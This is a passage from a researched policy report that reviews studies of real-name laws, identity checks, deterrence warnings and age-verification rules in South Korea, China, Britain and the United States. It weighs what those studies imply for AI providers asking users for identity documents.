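Cho and Kim's results for different kinds of users seem to contradict each other. When they grouped posts by how often the writer posted, swearing fell by the largest proportion among the heaviest users. People who wrote more than 15 posts a month swore in 2.11% of their posts before the law and 1.03% after it. Among people who posted once a month, the share fell from 19.03% to 16.06%.

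The researchers then looked at individuals. They took everyone who had sworn in the month before the law, and asked whether each of them swore again in the month after it. Here the law seemed to improve the behaviour of one-time posters, while heavy users seemed to get worse. The model was:

swore again = α + β₁T + β₂TG₂ + … + β₆TG₆ + e

T is 1 for people in the 2007 sample and 0 for those in the 2006 sample. G₂ to G₆ mark five groups of increasingly active users, with one-time posters as the baseline, and e is the unexplained variation. Cho and Kim estimated α at 0.301, β₁ at −0.301 and β₆ at 0.583. So the predicted chance of swearing again after the law was 0% for a one-time poster (0.301 − 0.301) and 58% for someone in the most active group (0.301 − 0.301 + 0.583).

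The model has no separate terms for light and heavy users in 2006. It separately compares the one-time posters and the heavy users of 2007 with everyone who swore in 2006. Someone who posts 20 times a month has many more chances to swear again than someone who posts once, with or without a law. The regression has probably picked up this difference, so it is weak evidence of how the law affected either group.

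The two analyses also measure different things. A heavy user who cut down from ten abusive posts a month to two would greatly improve the group's figures in one analysis but still count as someone who swore again in the other.

The simplest comparison of individuals shows almost no change in repeat swearing. In 2007, 31.7% of the 199 people who had sworn before the law did so again in the following month, compared with 30.2% of 378 people in 2006. The samples are small enough that the law could have reduced repeat swearing by several points without the study detecting it, but there is no sign that the law led most abusive users to stop.

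The improvement in the group figures may come from only a few people. Before the law, about 187 people a month belonged to the heaviest group, and they wrote more than three-quarters of the forum's posts. If a few dozen of them calmed down or left, the forum's average would have changed noticeably.

Some people did post less. During the first three weeks, the nickname forum's daily posts fell from 462 to 388, although the number of people posting hardly changed. Of those who had posted in the month before the law, 31% posted again in the month after, compared with 37% a year earlier. Cho and Kim conclude that the law did not directly discourage participation, because activity later rose with the election. The law may still have discouraged some posting at first, with excitement about the campaign then hiding the effect.

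### Replies, posts and the regulator's 0.9

Woo, Nah and Choi (2010), in *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구*, studied another well-known Korean community portal. They found that slander and swearing decreased in replies but not in original posts. Replies to abusive posts became less abusive, but abusive replies to inoffensive posts were as common as before.

People seem to have become less willing to retaliate in anger, while those who started the abuse carried on. This fits the idea that reminding people that they can be traced restrains impulsive people more than determined ones. But according to Cho and Kim, the study had a small sample and covered only the ten days before and ten days after the law, so it can't show whether the restraint lasted.

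Woo, Nah and Choi also found fewer posts and replies, more deleted posts, and fewer internet addresses used for posting. Son Ji-won, a lawyer who opposes real-name rules, cites the study as showing that the number of participants fell to about a third of its earlier level (Son and Jeong, 2019, *인터넷 실명제*, a printed debate about the law). That is a far larger effect than any Cho and Kim found. If both studies are right, the chilling effect differed greatly from one site to another.

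People who argue that the law failed usually quote a different number, a 0.9% fall in malicious comments. Poynter (2012), an American journalism institute, repeated a TechCrunch report that the law "only decreased malicious comments by 0.9%". Slashdot's *Will Real Name Policies Improve Comments?* gave the figure as .09%, with the decimal point misplaced.

Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012) quotes a fuller version from the Korea IT Times. In a study by the Korea Communications Commission, malicious comments made up 13.9% of all messages on internet forums in 2007, and the share fell by 0.9 percentage points to 13.0% in 2008. This is a relative decrease of about 6.5%. A relative decrease of 0.9% would have left the share at almost 13.8%.

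Even a decrease of 6.5% is small, but the comparison is a poor test of the law. It is unclear from the account which months the 2007 figure covers. If it includes the months after July, the baseline contains some of the law's effect, and the true fall may have been larger. The regulator also had no unaffected sites to compare with. Still, the figure makes a dramatic improvement across Korean forums unlikely.

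### Sites that stopped checking

In December 2011 the regulator announced that it would repeal the law. By the general election of April 2012, some news sites had already stopped verifying users, while others still demanded a name, registration number, birthday, home address and phone number. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) used this difference to compare 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites during the last two weeks of the campaign.

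On the sites that still verified people, 18.1% of comments contained swearing or name-calling, compared with 11.5% on other sites. Cho and Kwon suggest that the trouble of verification deterred moderate people, leaving those with strong opinions. They also suggest that after five years users had grown used to the law and no longer worried about it.

The first explanation has some support, because people who wrote at least ten comments produced 48% of all comments on the verifying sites and only 21% on the others. But this explains little of the gap in abuse, most of which is between equally active commenters. If the verifying sites had the same mix of light, moderate and heavy commenters as the others, and each group's rate of abuse stayed the same, their overall rate would have been about 17.1%.

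Only five of the 26 sites still verified users, and each site had decided for itself whether to do so. Those five may have had angrier readers or weaker moderation. Cho and Kwon adjusted for how much each person wrote but could not rule out such differences, so the study doesn't show that verification makes people ruder. It does suggest that by 2012 any deterrent effect of the checks was too weak to stand out from the ordinary differences between newspapers.

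The researchers also looked at people who logged in through a social media account, which put a link to their profile beside each comment. Of their comments, 10.7% were abusive, compared with 17.0% of everyone else's. Connectedness could explain the difference, but so could self-selection, because these commenters chose to link their profiles.

### Stolen data and foreign websites

In July 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The data included names, phone numbers and email addresses, according to Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011). IAPP's *Real name system to see its demise* (2011) also lists passwords and resident registration numbers. The Korea IT Times, as quoted by Global Voices, wrote that the victims made up more than half of the country's population, and blamed the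 real-name policy for making Korean sites prime targets.

It is unclear how much the law was to blame. Many sites had collected registration numbers before it existed, and the regulator did not apply it to social networks, so Cyworld might have held the data anyway. But the law did forbid the largest sites to stop collecting the numbers.

The theft also made the identity check less reliable. Koreans could not easily change their registration numbers, as they could a stolen password. Anyone with a stolen name and number might pass a check that only compared the two, and the police would then trace the abuse to an innocent person. A large breach can therefore reduce the chance of identifying a determined offender, while ordinary users remain as traceable as before.

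Foreign websites gave users an easier way to avoid verification. In 2009, YouTube refused to verify its Korean users and instead disabled uploads and comments for accounts set to South Korea. According to Global Voices, users could get around this just by choosing another country in their settings. The regulator considered punishing Google, YouTube's owner, and then exempted it. Korean companies complained that they had to pay for verification systems while their global competitors did not.

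Lee (2012) reported in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* that popular commentators and critics of the government also moved to foreign services such as Google and Twitter. This is good evidence that people left, but nobody seems to have measured how much abuse moved to those services too. Critics of a government have reason to avoid being traced even if they break no law, so a good deal of the speech that moved was probably lawful.

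### The Constitutional Court's rulings

The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law on 23 August 2012. The judges accepted the law's premise that people write more carefully when they know the authorities can identify them, and agreed that preventing defamation was a legitimate aim.

The court found that the state could achieve this aim in less harmful ways. Investigators could already trace most offenders through internet addresses. Offenders might escape by using someone else's computer, but under the real-name law they might also escape by entering someone else's name and registration number. The court thought that enforcing the existing laws on illegal posts would deter people more effectively than checking everyone in advance. In terms of the formula, it preferred to raise the chances of detection and punishment (d and s).

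The judges then compared the law's benefits with its harms. They noted that the regulator's own research contained no evidence of a significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts. Users could move to foreign sites or to social networks, which the law did not cover. The court said the law treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers". The stored data might leak, and people who weren't sure what was illegal might say nothing. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number could not post at all on many sites, an exclusion unrelated to misuse.

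The court required the government to show clear evidence of a public benefit before it would accept a restriction on speech, and the government had none. Cho and Kim's results are compatible with that finding, since a modest fall in swearing on one forum would not have met the standard. An AI company doesn't have to satisfy a constitutional court before it asks for a passport, but it also has to decide whether a small improvement is worth keeping a large store of identity documents.

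The separate rule for elections lasted longer. The court upheld it in 2015, reasoning that false claims on news sites can spread quickly during a short campaign. The Constitutional Court of Korea reversed that position in *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). The majority held that people would censor themselves for fear of political retaliation when free political speech matters most. It also found that the rule rested on an abstract possibility that unlawful posts would decline, not on any concrete risk.

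Three justices disagreed. They pointed out that readers saw only a mark showing that the writer had been verified, and that the election commission could obtain the data only on request. They considered it a reasonable precaution to make writers aware of the risk of breaking the law. This is essentially the argument for traceability without public disclosure, and these justices applied it even to political speech.

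Part of the 2007 law is still in force. In December 2022 the court voted five to four to uphold identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. The majority reasoned that these boards deal with matters of public interest, so their users should accept greater responsibility.

Many Koreans also want the wider law back. In an October 2019 poll cited by Jeong Wan, Son's opponent in the debate, 69.5% of respondents supported real names for online comments. That month the head of the Korea Communications Commission said he was considering new legislation, according to ETNews. Son replies that malicious comments continue even though the major portals still check identity indirectly when people sign up.

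### Real-name registration on Weibo

In December 2011, as South Korea was preparing to abandon its law, the city of Beijing ordered microblogging companies based there to register their users' real identities. The order covered Sina Weibo, a service similar to Twitter, and set a deadline of 16 March 2012. Users could still display a nickname. In its annual report to American regulators that April, Sina said it had not managed to verify all its users.

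China's Cybersecurity Law extended the principle to the whole country in 2017. Companies that offer online posting or messaging must obtain users' real identities and refuse to serve people who don't provide them. In practice a mobile phone number is usually enough, because phone companies have to register each number to an identity document. Since December 2019, phone companies have also scanned the customer's face when selling a new number. The police can therefore identify a user even if the website asks only for a phone number.

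Fu, Chan and Chau (2013) examined the effect of Weibo's real-name deadline as part of a larger study, *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China*. They collected about 111 million posts from the first half of 2012, written by some 350,000 users with more than 1,000 followers each. Their analysis suggested that the policy might have stopped some of these users from writing about social and political subjects.

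The timing makes this hard to interpret. On 15 March 2012, one day before the deadline, the Communist Party announced the removal of Bo Xilai, a powerful regional leader. Rumours of a coup followed, and at the end of the month Weibo suspended comments for three days. People may have avoided politics because of the scandal and the censorship around it. Users with more than 1,000 followers also had more to lose than most, so users with fewer followers may have reacted less.

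The study provides little evidence about deliberate misuse in the ordinary sense, such as fraud or harassment. The Chinese authorities also punish political criticism that would be lawful elsewhere, so a fall in the posts they dislike may be mostly a chilling effect. But the study supports the Korean court's fear that people who expect to be traced may avoid lawful subjects as well as unlawful ones.

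### Locations and a national internet identity

In April 2022 Weibo began to show where its users were posting from, by province for people in China and by country for those abroad. Users cannot switch this off. The company said it wanted to stop people from spreading rumours while pretending to be at the scene of an event. National rules that took effect in August 2022 required platforms in general to display users' locations.

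The authorities could already find out where users were, so the change mainly affected what readers knew. A label such as "Shanghai" does not identify anyone, but a label may expose a writer to hostility, for example by showing that they are criticising the government from abroad. Someone who wants to hide their location can route their connection through another place, and sellers soon advertised services for doing so. Here too, ordinary users lose some privacy, although a determined deceiver can pay to get round the rule.

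China changed how it carries out the checks in July 2025, when rules took effect for a national network identity. The state issues this identity to people who register with their identity documents. A website that accepts it receives confirmation that the user's identity has been verified, but normally not their name or identity number. The rules describe the scheme as voluntary.

A system of this kind would reduce the damage from a breach like the one at Nate and Cyworld, because websites would not hold users' registration numbers. But it gives the state the information that links people to their accounts, which worries Chinese critics of the scheme. It adds little deterrence, since the authorities could already trace most users through their phone numbers.

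### Identity rules for Chinese AI services

China also requires identity checks for AI. Its rules on "deep synthesis", which covers software that generates text, images, audio and video, took effect in January 2023. Providers must verify users by phone number, identity document, company registration code or the national network identity, and may not let unverified users publish information through the service. A draft of China's 2023 rules for generative AI repeated the requirement to collect real identities. The final version left that clause out, but the earlier laws still apply.

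This is the closest national parallel to the checks that OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced, and it applies to far more people. Yet no public study appears to have measured its effect on misuse. One difficulty is that the duty was already in force when the main Chinese chatbots opened to the general public in the second half of 2023, so there is no earlier period without checks to compare with. A comparison with foreign chatbots would not isolate the effect of identity checks either, because the services also differ in their users and safeguards.

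No study appears to have measured whether people ask Chinese chatbots fewer questions about sensitive subjects because the provider can identify them. This would be difficult to measure because the models often refuse to discuss such subjects. Someone who never raises a subject may be afraid of being traced, or may have learned that the chatbot won't answer.

There is better evidence that people will rent verified accounts, although it comes from video games. In 2021 China limited children to about three hours of online gaming in a normal week and required game companies to enforce the limit through real-name registration. Children could get around the limit by using an account registered to an adult. That September Tencent, China's largest games company, said it had taken action against more than 20 platforms that rented or sold accounts. A person who wants to misuse a chatbot could rent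 an account in the same way, and some people in China already buy access to foreign AI services through accounts that others have opened.

The registration duty also applies only to services. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish open-weight models, and a person who runs one on their own hardware needs no phone number or network identity. A user with enough skill and computing power can therefore avoid the check without renting an account or travelling abroad.

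## How people behave in private when told they can be traced

South Korea's law applied to public posts, whereas people misuse chatbots in private. People who look for illegal sexual images, break into computers or pay to knock a website offline also act in private, and often know they are breaking the law. Researchers have shown warnings to all three groups and recorded what they did next.

Nobody in these trials had to provide an identity document. The true chance of linking an act to a person (a in the formula for the expected cost of misuse) stayed the same, and only people's beliefs about it could change. The trials don't fully isolate the effect of those beliefs, since a warning also interrupts people, and they may learn from it for the first time that something is illegal. The trials still resemble AI misuse more closely than comment forums do.

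### Warnings on a decoy website

Researchers in Australia built a working bodybuilding website called GetFit and advertised it on social media to men aged 18 to 30. The site carried a fake advertisement for "barely legal" pornography, which features adults who look younger. The researchers used this as a stand-in for child sexual abuse material, which they could not lawfully or ethically offer. Visitors did not know they were in an experiment.

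Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, randomly assigned 419 men to five groups after they clicked on the advertisement. One group went straight to the entrance page of the supposed pornography site. The others first saw a full-screen warning, which they had to dismiss. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations, the tracing message was "Police may obtain IP addresses to track users" (an IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection). The other three messages concerned, respectively, possible arrest, harm to the viewer and distress to the performers.

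Without a warning, 27% of the men turned back. The odds of turning back were 2.64 times as high after the tracing message and 2.99 times as high after the arrest message, which implies that about 49% and 52% of the men in those groups turned back. Because the tracing group had only 81 men, the tracing message's true effect could plausibly be an increase of anywhere from 8 to 36 percentage points.

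The threat of tracing probably doesn't account for the whole improvement. Every warning covered the screen and began by pointing out that the women might look younger than they were, so any warning might have made a man stop and think. The researchers didn't test a neutral message, but the least effective warning, which was about harm, turned back 38%. If the interruption alone explains that result, the threat of tracing added about 11 percentage points, and the groups were too small to reliably distinguish a gap of that size from chance.

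A second trial on GetFit advertised free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) found that 60% of men who saw no warning tried to enter. The share fell to 43% among those who read that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and to 38% when the message included an animation of a man being arrested.

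Fear of the police may not be necessary to turn people back. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) compared a deterrent warning with messages about therapy. Three-quarters of the men who saw no message tried to enter the pornography site, compared with 35% to 47% of those who saw one. The deterrent message raised the odds of turning back about fivefold, and the therapeutic messages raised them three- to fourfold. The therapeutic messages worked nearly as well even though an offer of help gives people no new reason to expect identification.

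All three trials measured whether a man tried to enter one site on one occasion. A man who turned back may have found similar material elsewhere soon afterward.

### Millions of searches

Pornhub, a large pornography site, provides evidence over a longer period. From early 2021 it showed British users a warning when they searched for terms linked to child sexual abuse. In March 2022 it added a simple chatbot that directed them to an anonymous helpline. The warning was about the law and the help available, so it tested the effect of legal consequences more than the effect of tracing.

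*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of searches that triggered the warning fell from 0.101% in July 2021, when the site used only the warning, to 0.080% in July 2022, when it also used the chatbot. The share was 0.088% in July 2023, after the site had switched the chatbot off. This pattern suggests that the chatbot reduced these searches by up to a fifth.

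The evaluation's results warrant caution. Pornhub supplied no data from before the first warning, so the evaluation cannot measure the effect of the warning itself. The site also changed the wording twice in the two months before it switched off the chatbot. After the chatbot returned in August 2023, the share of searches did not differ significantly from the original period with the warning alone.

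Almost 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as 82% of users, but one user can have many sessions. Pornhub identified each session by a browser cookie, which could last for months but would not carry over to a private window. Some people would have searched only once even without a warning. The evaluators also found 5,637 sessions in which repeated warnings seemed to make no difference.

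Many people stayed on Pornhub after the warning. In about 37% of the sessions with a warning, the user's first recorded action was a forbidden search, and these users typically went on to watch other videos on the site. Scanlan and colleagues don't know whether these users later tried other websites or the dark web, which people reach through anonymity software such as Tor.

Tor hides a user's IP address, so a threat to trace it is hard to believe. Ó Ciardha and colleagues tested warnings on Ahmia, a search engine for Tor sites that already blocked searches for child sexual abuse material and offered a link to a self-help programme. For 70 days in 2025, Ahmia rotated eight new messages and a neutral one, choosing among them at random on seven of those days. The messages covered legal risk, harm to children, self-control and distress, but none contained a threat to trace users.

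On the random days, people who saw the neutral message clicked through to help 12.2% of the time. All eight other messages drew more clicks. The most effective one, which stressed that searching adds to the harm done to children, raised the odds of a click by 76%. But the share of searches that triggered a warning did not detectably change when the campaign began (odds ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.13), and it did not depend on the message. Ahmia already showed a warning before the campaign, so the study compares different warnings and cannot show what would happen without one.

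So the best message depends on the goal. Threats of tracing and arrest worked best for turning people away from the decoy site, and messages about harm worked best for getting Tor users to seek help.

Some people ignore any message. *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* reports interviews with people the police had caught. Most of them had never seen a warning online, and those who had seen one closed the page or carried on. People who stopped at the first warning would be less likely to appear in this sample, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common stopping is.

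### Intruders who left sooner

Warnings have less effect on people who have already broken into a computer. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, ran two experiments with decoy computers built for intruders to attack, 86 in the first and 502 in the second. Some of the computers showed a warning banner to anyone who broke in.

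The banner significantly shortened intrusions, but it did not make intruders leave immediately or reduce the number of intrusions. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that people continue to offend but do so less, or more cautiously. The effect on repeat visits was weaker on computers with fast connections, perhaps because these were more useful to the intruders.

A shorter visit may not be less harmful. In a later experiment by the same group, the banner had no significant effect on whether intruders explored the computer or changed its file permissions, according to *David Maimon*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile of the lead researcher. Likewise, an AI user who reads a warning and leaves after ten minutes may already have working malware.

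Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) review several such experiments in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* and report that banners did not reduce the number of first or repeat intrusions. They also note a common criticism, that the studies cannot distinguish human intruders from automated programs. Programs don't read banners, so their presence in the data could hide a larger effect on people. However, Maimon told START, a research consortium on terrorism, that the findings may not apply to government and financial networks, which attract more sophisticated hackers.

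### Police adverts for would-be attackers

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a person's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for around $10 to $20 a month. Many targets are people playing online games, and many customers are young players with little technical skill. These customers resemble opportunistic AI misusers.

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The adverts warned that the attacks were illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks on targets in Britain with those on targets in the United States, where the adverts did not run. It set the number of attacks in each country to 100 in June 2016 and measured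 how fast the figure grew.

| | Slope during 2017 | Slope during the adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| United States | 5.3 | 6.8 |

Growth in Britain stopped, while growth in the United States accelerated. If Britain would otherwise have followed the American pattern, the adverts lowered its slope by 4.8:

(−0.1 − 3.2) − (6.8 − 5.3) = −4.8

Attacks on Britain stayed flat until August, about two months after the adverts ended, then rose sharply. Collier and colleagues conclude that the campaign caused a clear and lasting reduction. In the University of Cambridge's *Prevention better than cure*, a member of the team said the adverts seemed to deter newcomers but might not work on people already involved.

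The comparison is suggestive, but police ran the campaign in only one country and did not choose that country at random. On 19 December 2017, just before the adverts began, a British court sentenced a 19-year-old over a booter called vDOS. In April 2018 the police took down another booter, Webstresser, and planned to visit or warn 250 of its British users. Either event could have discouraged buyers, although the researchers estimate that the fall in attacks on Britain after the vDOS sentence lasted only three weeks. They also grouped attacks by the victim's country, which is an imperfect guide to where the buyer lived. Records from one booter show that 48% of its attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands.

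In a larger study, Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven later campaigns in six European countries, using six similar countries for comparison and about two million recorded attacks. The results were mixed, with no clear short-term reduction in attacks. The campaigns varied, and Google ended the Norwegian one early, so a modest effect remains possible. But it no longer looks as if police can reliably repeat the British result.

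Collier and colleagues also estimated the effects of arrests, court cases and closures, using a model of this form:

log(expected attacks per week) = β₀ + β₁t + season + γD

Here t is time, and D is 1 in the weeks affected by an event and 0 otherwise. The percentage change due to the event is e^γ − 1. For the FBI's action against several booters in December 2018, γ was −0.393, which gives a fall of about 32%.

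| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| vDOS sentence, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Webstresser takedown, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentence for an author of the Mirai attack software and other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI arrests three operators and seizes booter websites, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

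The researchers first looked for unusual drops and then matched them to events in the news, which makes a coincidental match more likely. They found no consistent effect of court cases in general. Punishing a few people publicly may remind others of the risk, but the effect seems to fade within weeks.

Some buyers and sellers adapted. After the FBI's action, one surviving booter took about 60% of the recovering market, and in March 2019 a closed booter reopened under a similar name. Attackers also seem to have switched to methods the researchers' sensors could not record. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the takedown.

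Not everyone goes to that trouble. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to earlier research that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the rest may have found another booter. Nobody tracked what individuals did after seeing the police adverts, so we don't know whether they gave up, used a different search engine or took up another kind of hacking.

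### Lawful reading after the Snowden disclosures

People can also change their lawful behaviour when they believe someone is watching. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The disclosures made internet users more aware of monitoring that was already under way, much as the GetFit warnings reminded visitors of what the police could already do.

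*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) summarises two well-known studies of how people behaved after the disclosures. In one, Penney examined more than 81 million views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects, such as terrorism, and found that traffic fell significantly. Reading an encyclopaedia is lawful, and most of the readers were presumably students, journalists or curious people.

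One objection is that interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably sent many people to these articles, so traffic might have declined by June anyway. View counts also can't show whether the same people stopped reading, or whether they found the information elsewhere.

Marthews and Tucker made a broader comparison, using 523,340 observations of Google searches in 41 countries. The search terms included some that might interest a government, some that were personally embarrassing, and some that were neutral. Searches for both kinds of sensitive term fell, even though the NSA had no obvious reason to care about the embarrassing ones.

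Their data came from Google Trends, which shows the relative popularity of a term but not who searched for it. Some of the decline on Google may also have come from people taking the same questions to a place where they felt safer. A third study in the same summary found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, jumped in June 2013.

Festic and colleagues tested the mechanism in an experiment. Over six weeks in 2023, they sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts, each with a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. In 70% of cases, chosen at random, the material drew attention to the collection of personal data. For instance, everyone might read about abortion bans in American states, but some read that women were deleting period-tracking apps because they feared how others might use the data. Participants could then search for information,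 and they reported how they felt about sharing an opinion or disclosing something personal.

The same people were less comfortable with all three activities after reading about data collection. Comfort with sharing opinions fell by 0.17 on a five-point scale. The odds that someone felt comfortable searching and supplied a link to what they found fell by 13%, which would lower an even chance to about 47%. The odds of disclosing personal information fell by 23%.

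The effects are small, and their cause is not entirely clear. The material raised people's sense of being watched by only 0.04 on a five-point scale, much less than it reduced their comfort with sharing opinions. Some articles may have made the topic itself seem more frightening. In another experiment summarised by Festic and colleagues, 500 mostly female Austrian students received lessons about privacy and data collection, which had no significant effect on their behaviour.

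### Notices in AI chats

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured what people ask AI systems for after being told that the provider has identified them or is monitoring their conversations. Researchers have tested other kinds of notice.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers recruited 2,800 people to discuss a personal dispute with a chatbot that was instructed to treat their actions as reasonable. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and some also read about the social harm this could do. The banners changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

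*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reported a more positive result. In this trial of 1,500 people, those who learned that a chatbot was meant to persuade them about a public policy were less persuaded. The trial also showed that people often miss or misremember such notices. About 21% of those who saw the notice did not recall it correctly, and 29.5% of the control group reported seeing a label that had never appeared.

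A tracing notice might have similar problems, since some users would overlook it and others might already assume that the provider can identify them. Neither trial involved people with harmful intentions, so neither gives a good estimate of deterrence.

Innocent users may have a lot to hold back. In a 2026 survey of 1,944 American adults, 32% of those who used AI had told a chatbot something they kept from people close to them (PPC Land, *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots*, 2026). Most respondents didn't know that chatbot companies usually train their models on these conversations. DuckDuckGo, which commissioned the survey, markets itself on privacy and has an interest in such findings. Still, many people evidently confide in chatbots, and a reminder that someone may read the conversation could stop them from asking about an illness or an abusive partner.

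### A warning in place of a document

When a user makes a suspicious request, an AI provider could truthfully warn them that it keeps records, can link those records to a payment card or internet connection, and may report serious crimes. The provider would not need to collect identity documents, which hackers could steal. The user would also see the warning while deciding whether to continue, whereas an identity check may have happened months earlier.

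The trials suggest that a warning could achieve part of what identity verification is supposed to do, particularly among newcomers and people not yet committed to misuse. None of the trials compared a warning with an identity check, so they can't show how much more a check would deter people. The warning would also have to be credible. People who use Tor or run an open-weight model at home have good reason to disbelieve a threat to trace them. If a provider never acts on its warnings, its own users may learn to ignore them.

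Warnings also discourage innocent people, who may greatly outnumber the misusers. Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI model about dangerous chemicals and 20 of them mean harm. A warning as effective as the tracing message on GetFit would make about four of the 20 give up. If it also discouraged 3% of the other 980, about 29 people with legitimate questions would go without an answer, perhaps including a worried parent or someone testing the model for flaws.

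The balance depends heavily on who sees the warning. Pornhub's warning appeared in fewer than 0.2% of sessions because only particular search terms triggered it. A provider that warned only people whose requests looked clearly harmful would disturb far fewer innocent users than one that warned everyone, but it would have to recognise those requests.

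## Age checks on pornography sites and where users went

Researchers in the warning trials could not track where people went after turning back. Laws that make pornography sites check visitors' ages are a better test of displacement because they impose a check on some sites while similar free sites without one remain easy to reach. Several research teams have tracked where the audience went.

### What the laws require

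Since 1 January 2023, Louisiana has required websites on which more than a third of the material is pornographic to verify that visitors are at least 18, using government-issued ID or a commercial verification service. Sites that don't comply risk fines of up to $5,000 a day. By January 2026, 25 states had active laws of this kind, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in June 2025 by six votes to three.

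Pornhub, the largest site, accepted the age check in Louisiana, where it received only confirmation that a visitor was over 18. Most other states required more intrusive checks, and Pornhub blocked everyone in those states. XVideos, a large competitor based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws.

Britain's Online Safety Act has required "highly effective" age checks since January 2025 on sites that publish their own pornography, and since 25 July 2025 on sites where users upload it. Visitors can't just tick a box to say they are adults, but they can often avoid showing a document. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, examined pornography sites for its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) and found that 68% of completed checks used software that estimates age from a person's face. A face estimate doesn't establish who someone is, so the typical British check is less demanding than an AI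 company's passport check.

### Searches before and after the American laws

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google search data to compare states that adopted these laws with states that had not. Their method, synthetic control, builds an artificial comparison state from a weighted mix of real ones. In its simplest form, the researchers choose the weights w that minimise

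Σₘ (Y₁ₘ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₘ)²

Here Y₁ₘ is the search score of the state with the law in week m, before the law took effect, and Yⱼₘ is the score of comparison state j in the same week. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The estimated effect is the average gap between the state's score and the weighted mix's score in the weeks after the law took effect.

Suppose a state's search score for Pornhub averaged 80 before the law, and the average of two other states, which scored 90 and 70, tracked it closely. After the law, the other two states score 88 and 68, so their average is 78. If the state with the law now scores 39, the law has halved its searches. Lang and colleagues used a more flexible version of this method that handles many states adopting laws at different times.

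Over the three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. A VPN (virtual private network) routes a connection through another location, so a user in Texas can appear to be in California.

Pornhub started with about three times as many searches as XVideos, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. If Pornhub had 300 searches and XVideos had 100, Pornhub would lose 153 and XVideos would gain 48. XVideos's gain would offset nearly a third of Pornhub's loss, and total searches for the two sites would fall by about 26%. But the two sites had only about 40% of the market, and other sites may have gained too.

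The team registered its hypotheses and main method in advance but later made changes, such as cutting the list of search terms to four. It also repeated the analysis with other reasonable dates and methods, which gave 800 estimates for each term. An earlier version of the study, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), reports that about 98% of the estimates showed a fall in searches for Pornhub and about 99% showed a rise for XVideos. The result for VPNs was less consistent, with 81% showing a rise. All the exceptions came from analyses that dated the change to when a law passed, before anyone had to comply.

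Search data also exclude people who type a site's address or use a bookmark, and they can't separate children from adults. Google infers a searcher's location from their internet connection, so someone in Texas who uses a VPN may be missing from the Texas figures while still visiting Pornhub.

Pornhub's blocks also complicate the comparison with AI companies, because people in most of these states had no check to pass. Louisiana, the exception, had a check that revealed very little about the visitor, yet searches for Pornhub fell there by about 35 points on Google's 100-point scale, compared with an average of 34 points across all the states studied. One state is weak evidence, but a fairly private check seems to have deterred about as many people as a complete block.

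### Time spent on the sites

In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) used the browsing records of about 550,000 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. The records included visits made through a VPN, and the researchers knew where participants lived. They compared people in states where Pornhub had closed with people in states where it remained open, from 16 weeks before each closure to eight weeks after it.

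Sites that ignored the laws accounted for about half of the time people had spent on the 25 most popular sites, so the laws were unlikely to affect that half. The table shows what happened to the other half.

| Response | Minutes per device per week | Share of earlier time on complying sites |
|---|---|---|
| Continued on the same sites, mostly by VPN | 1.41 | 59% |
| Moved to sites that ignored the laws | 0.49 | 21% |
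| Stopped | 0.49 | 21% |

Half of the browsing time that the complying sites lost went to their competitors. Total time on the top 25 sites fell by only about 10%.

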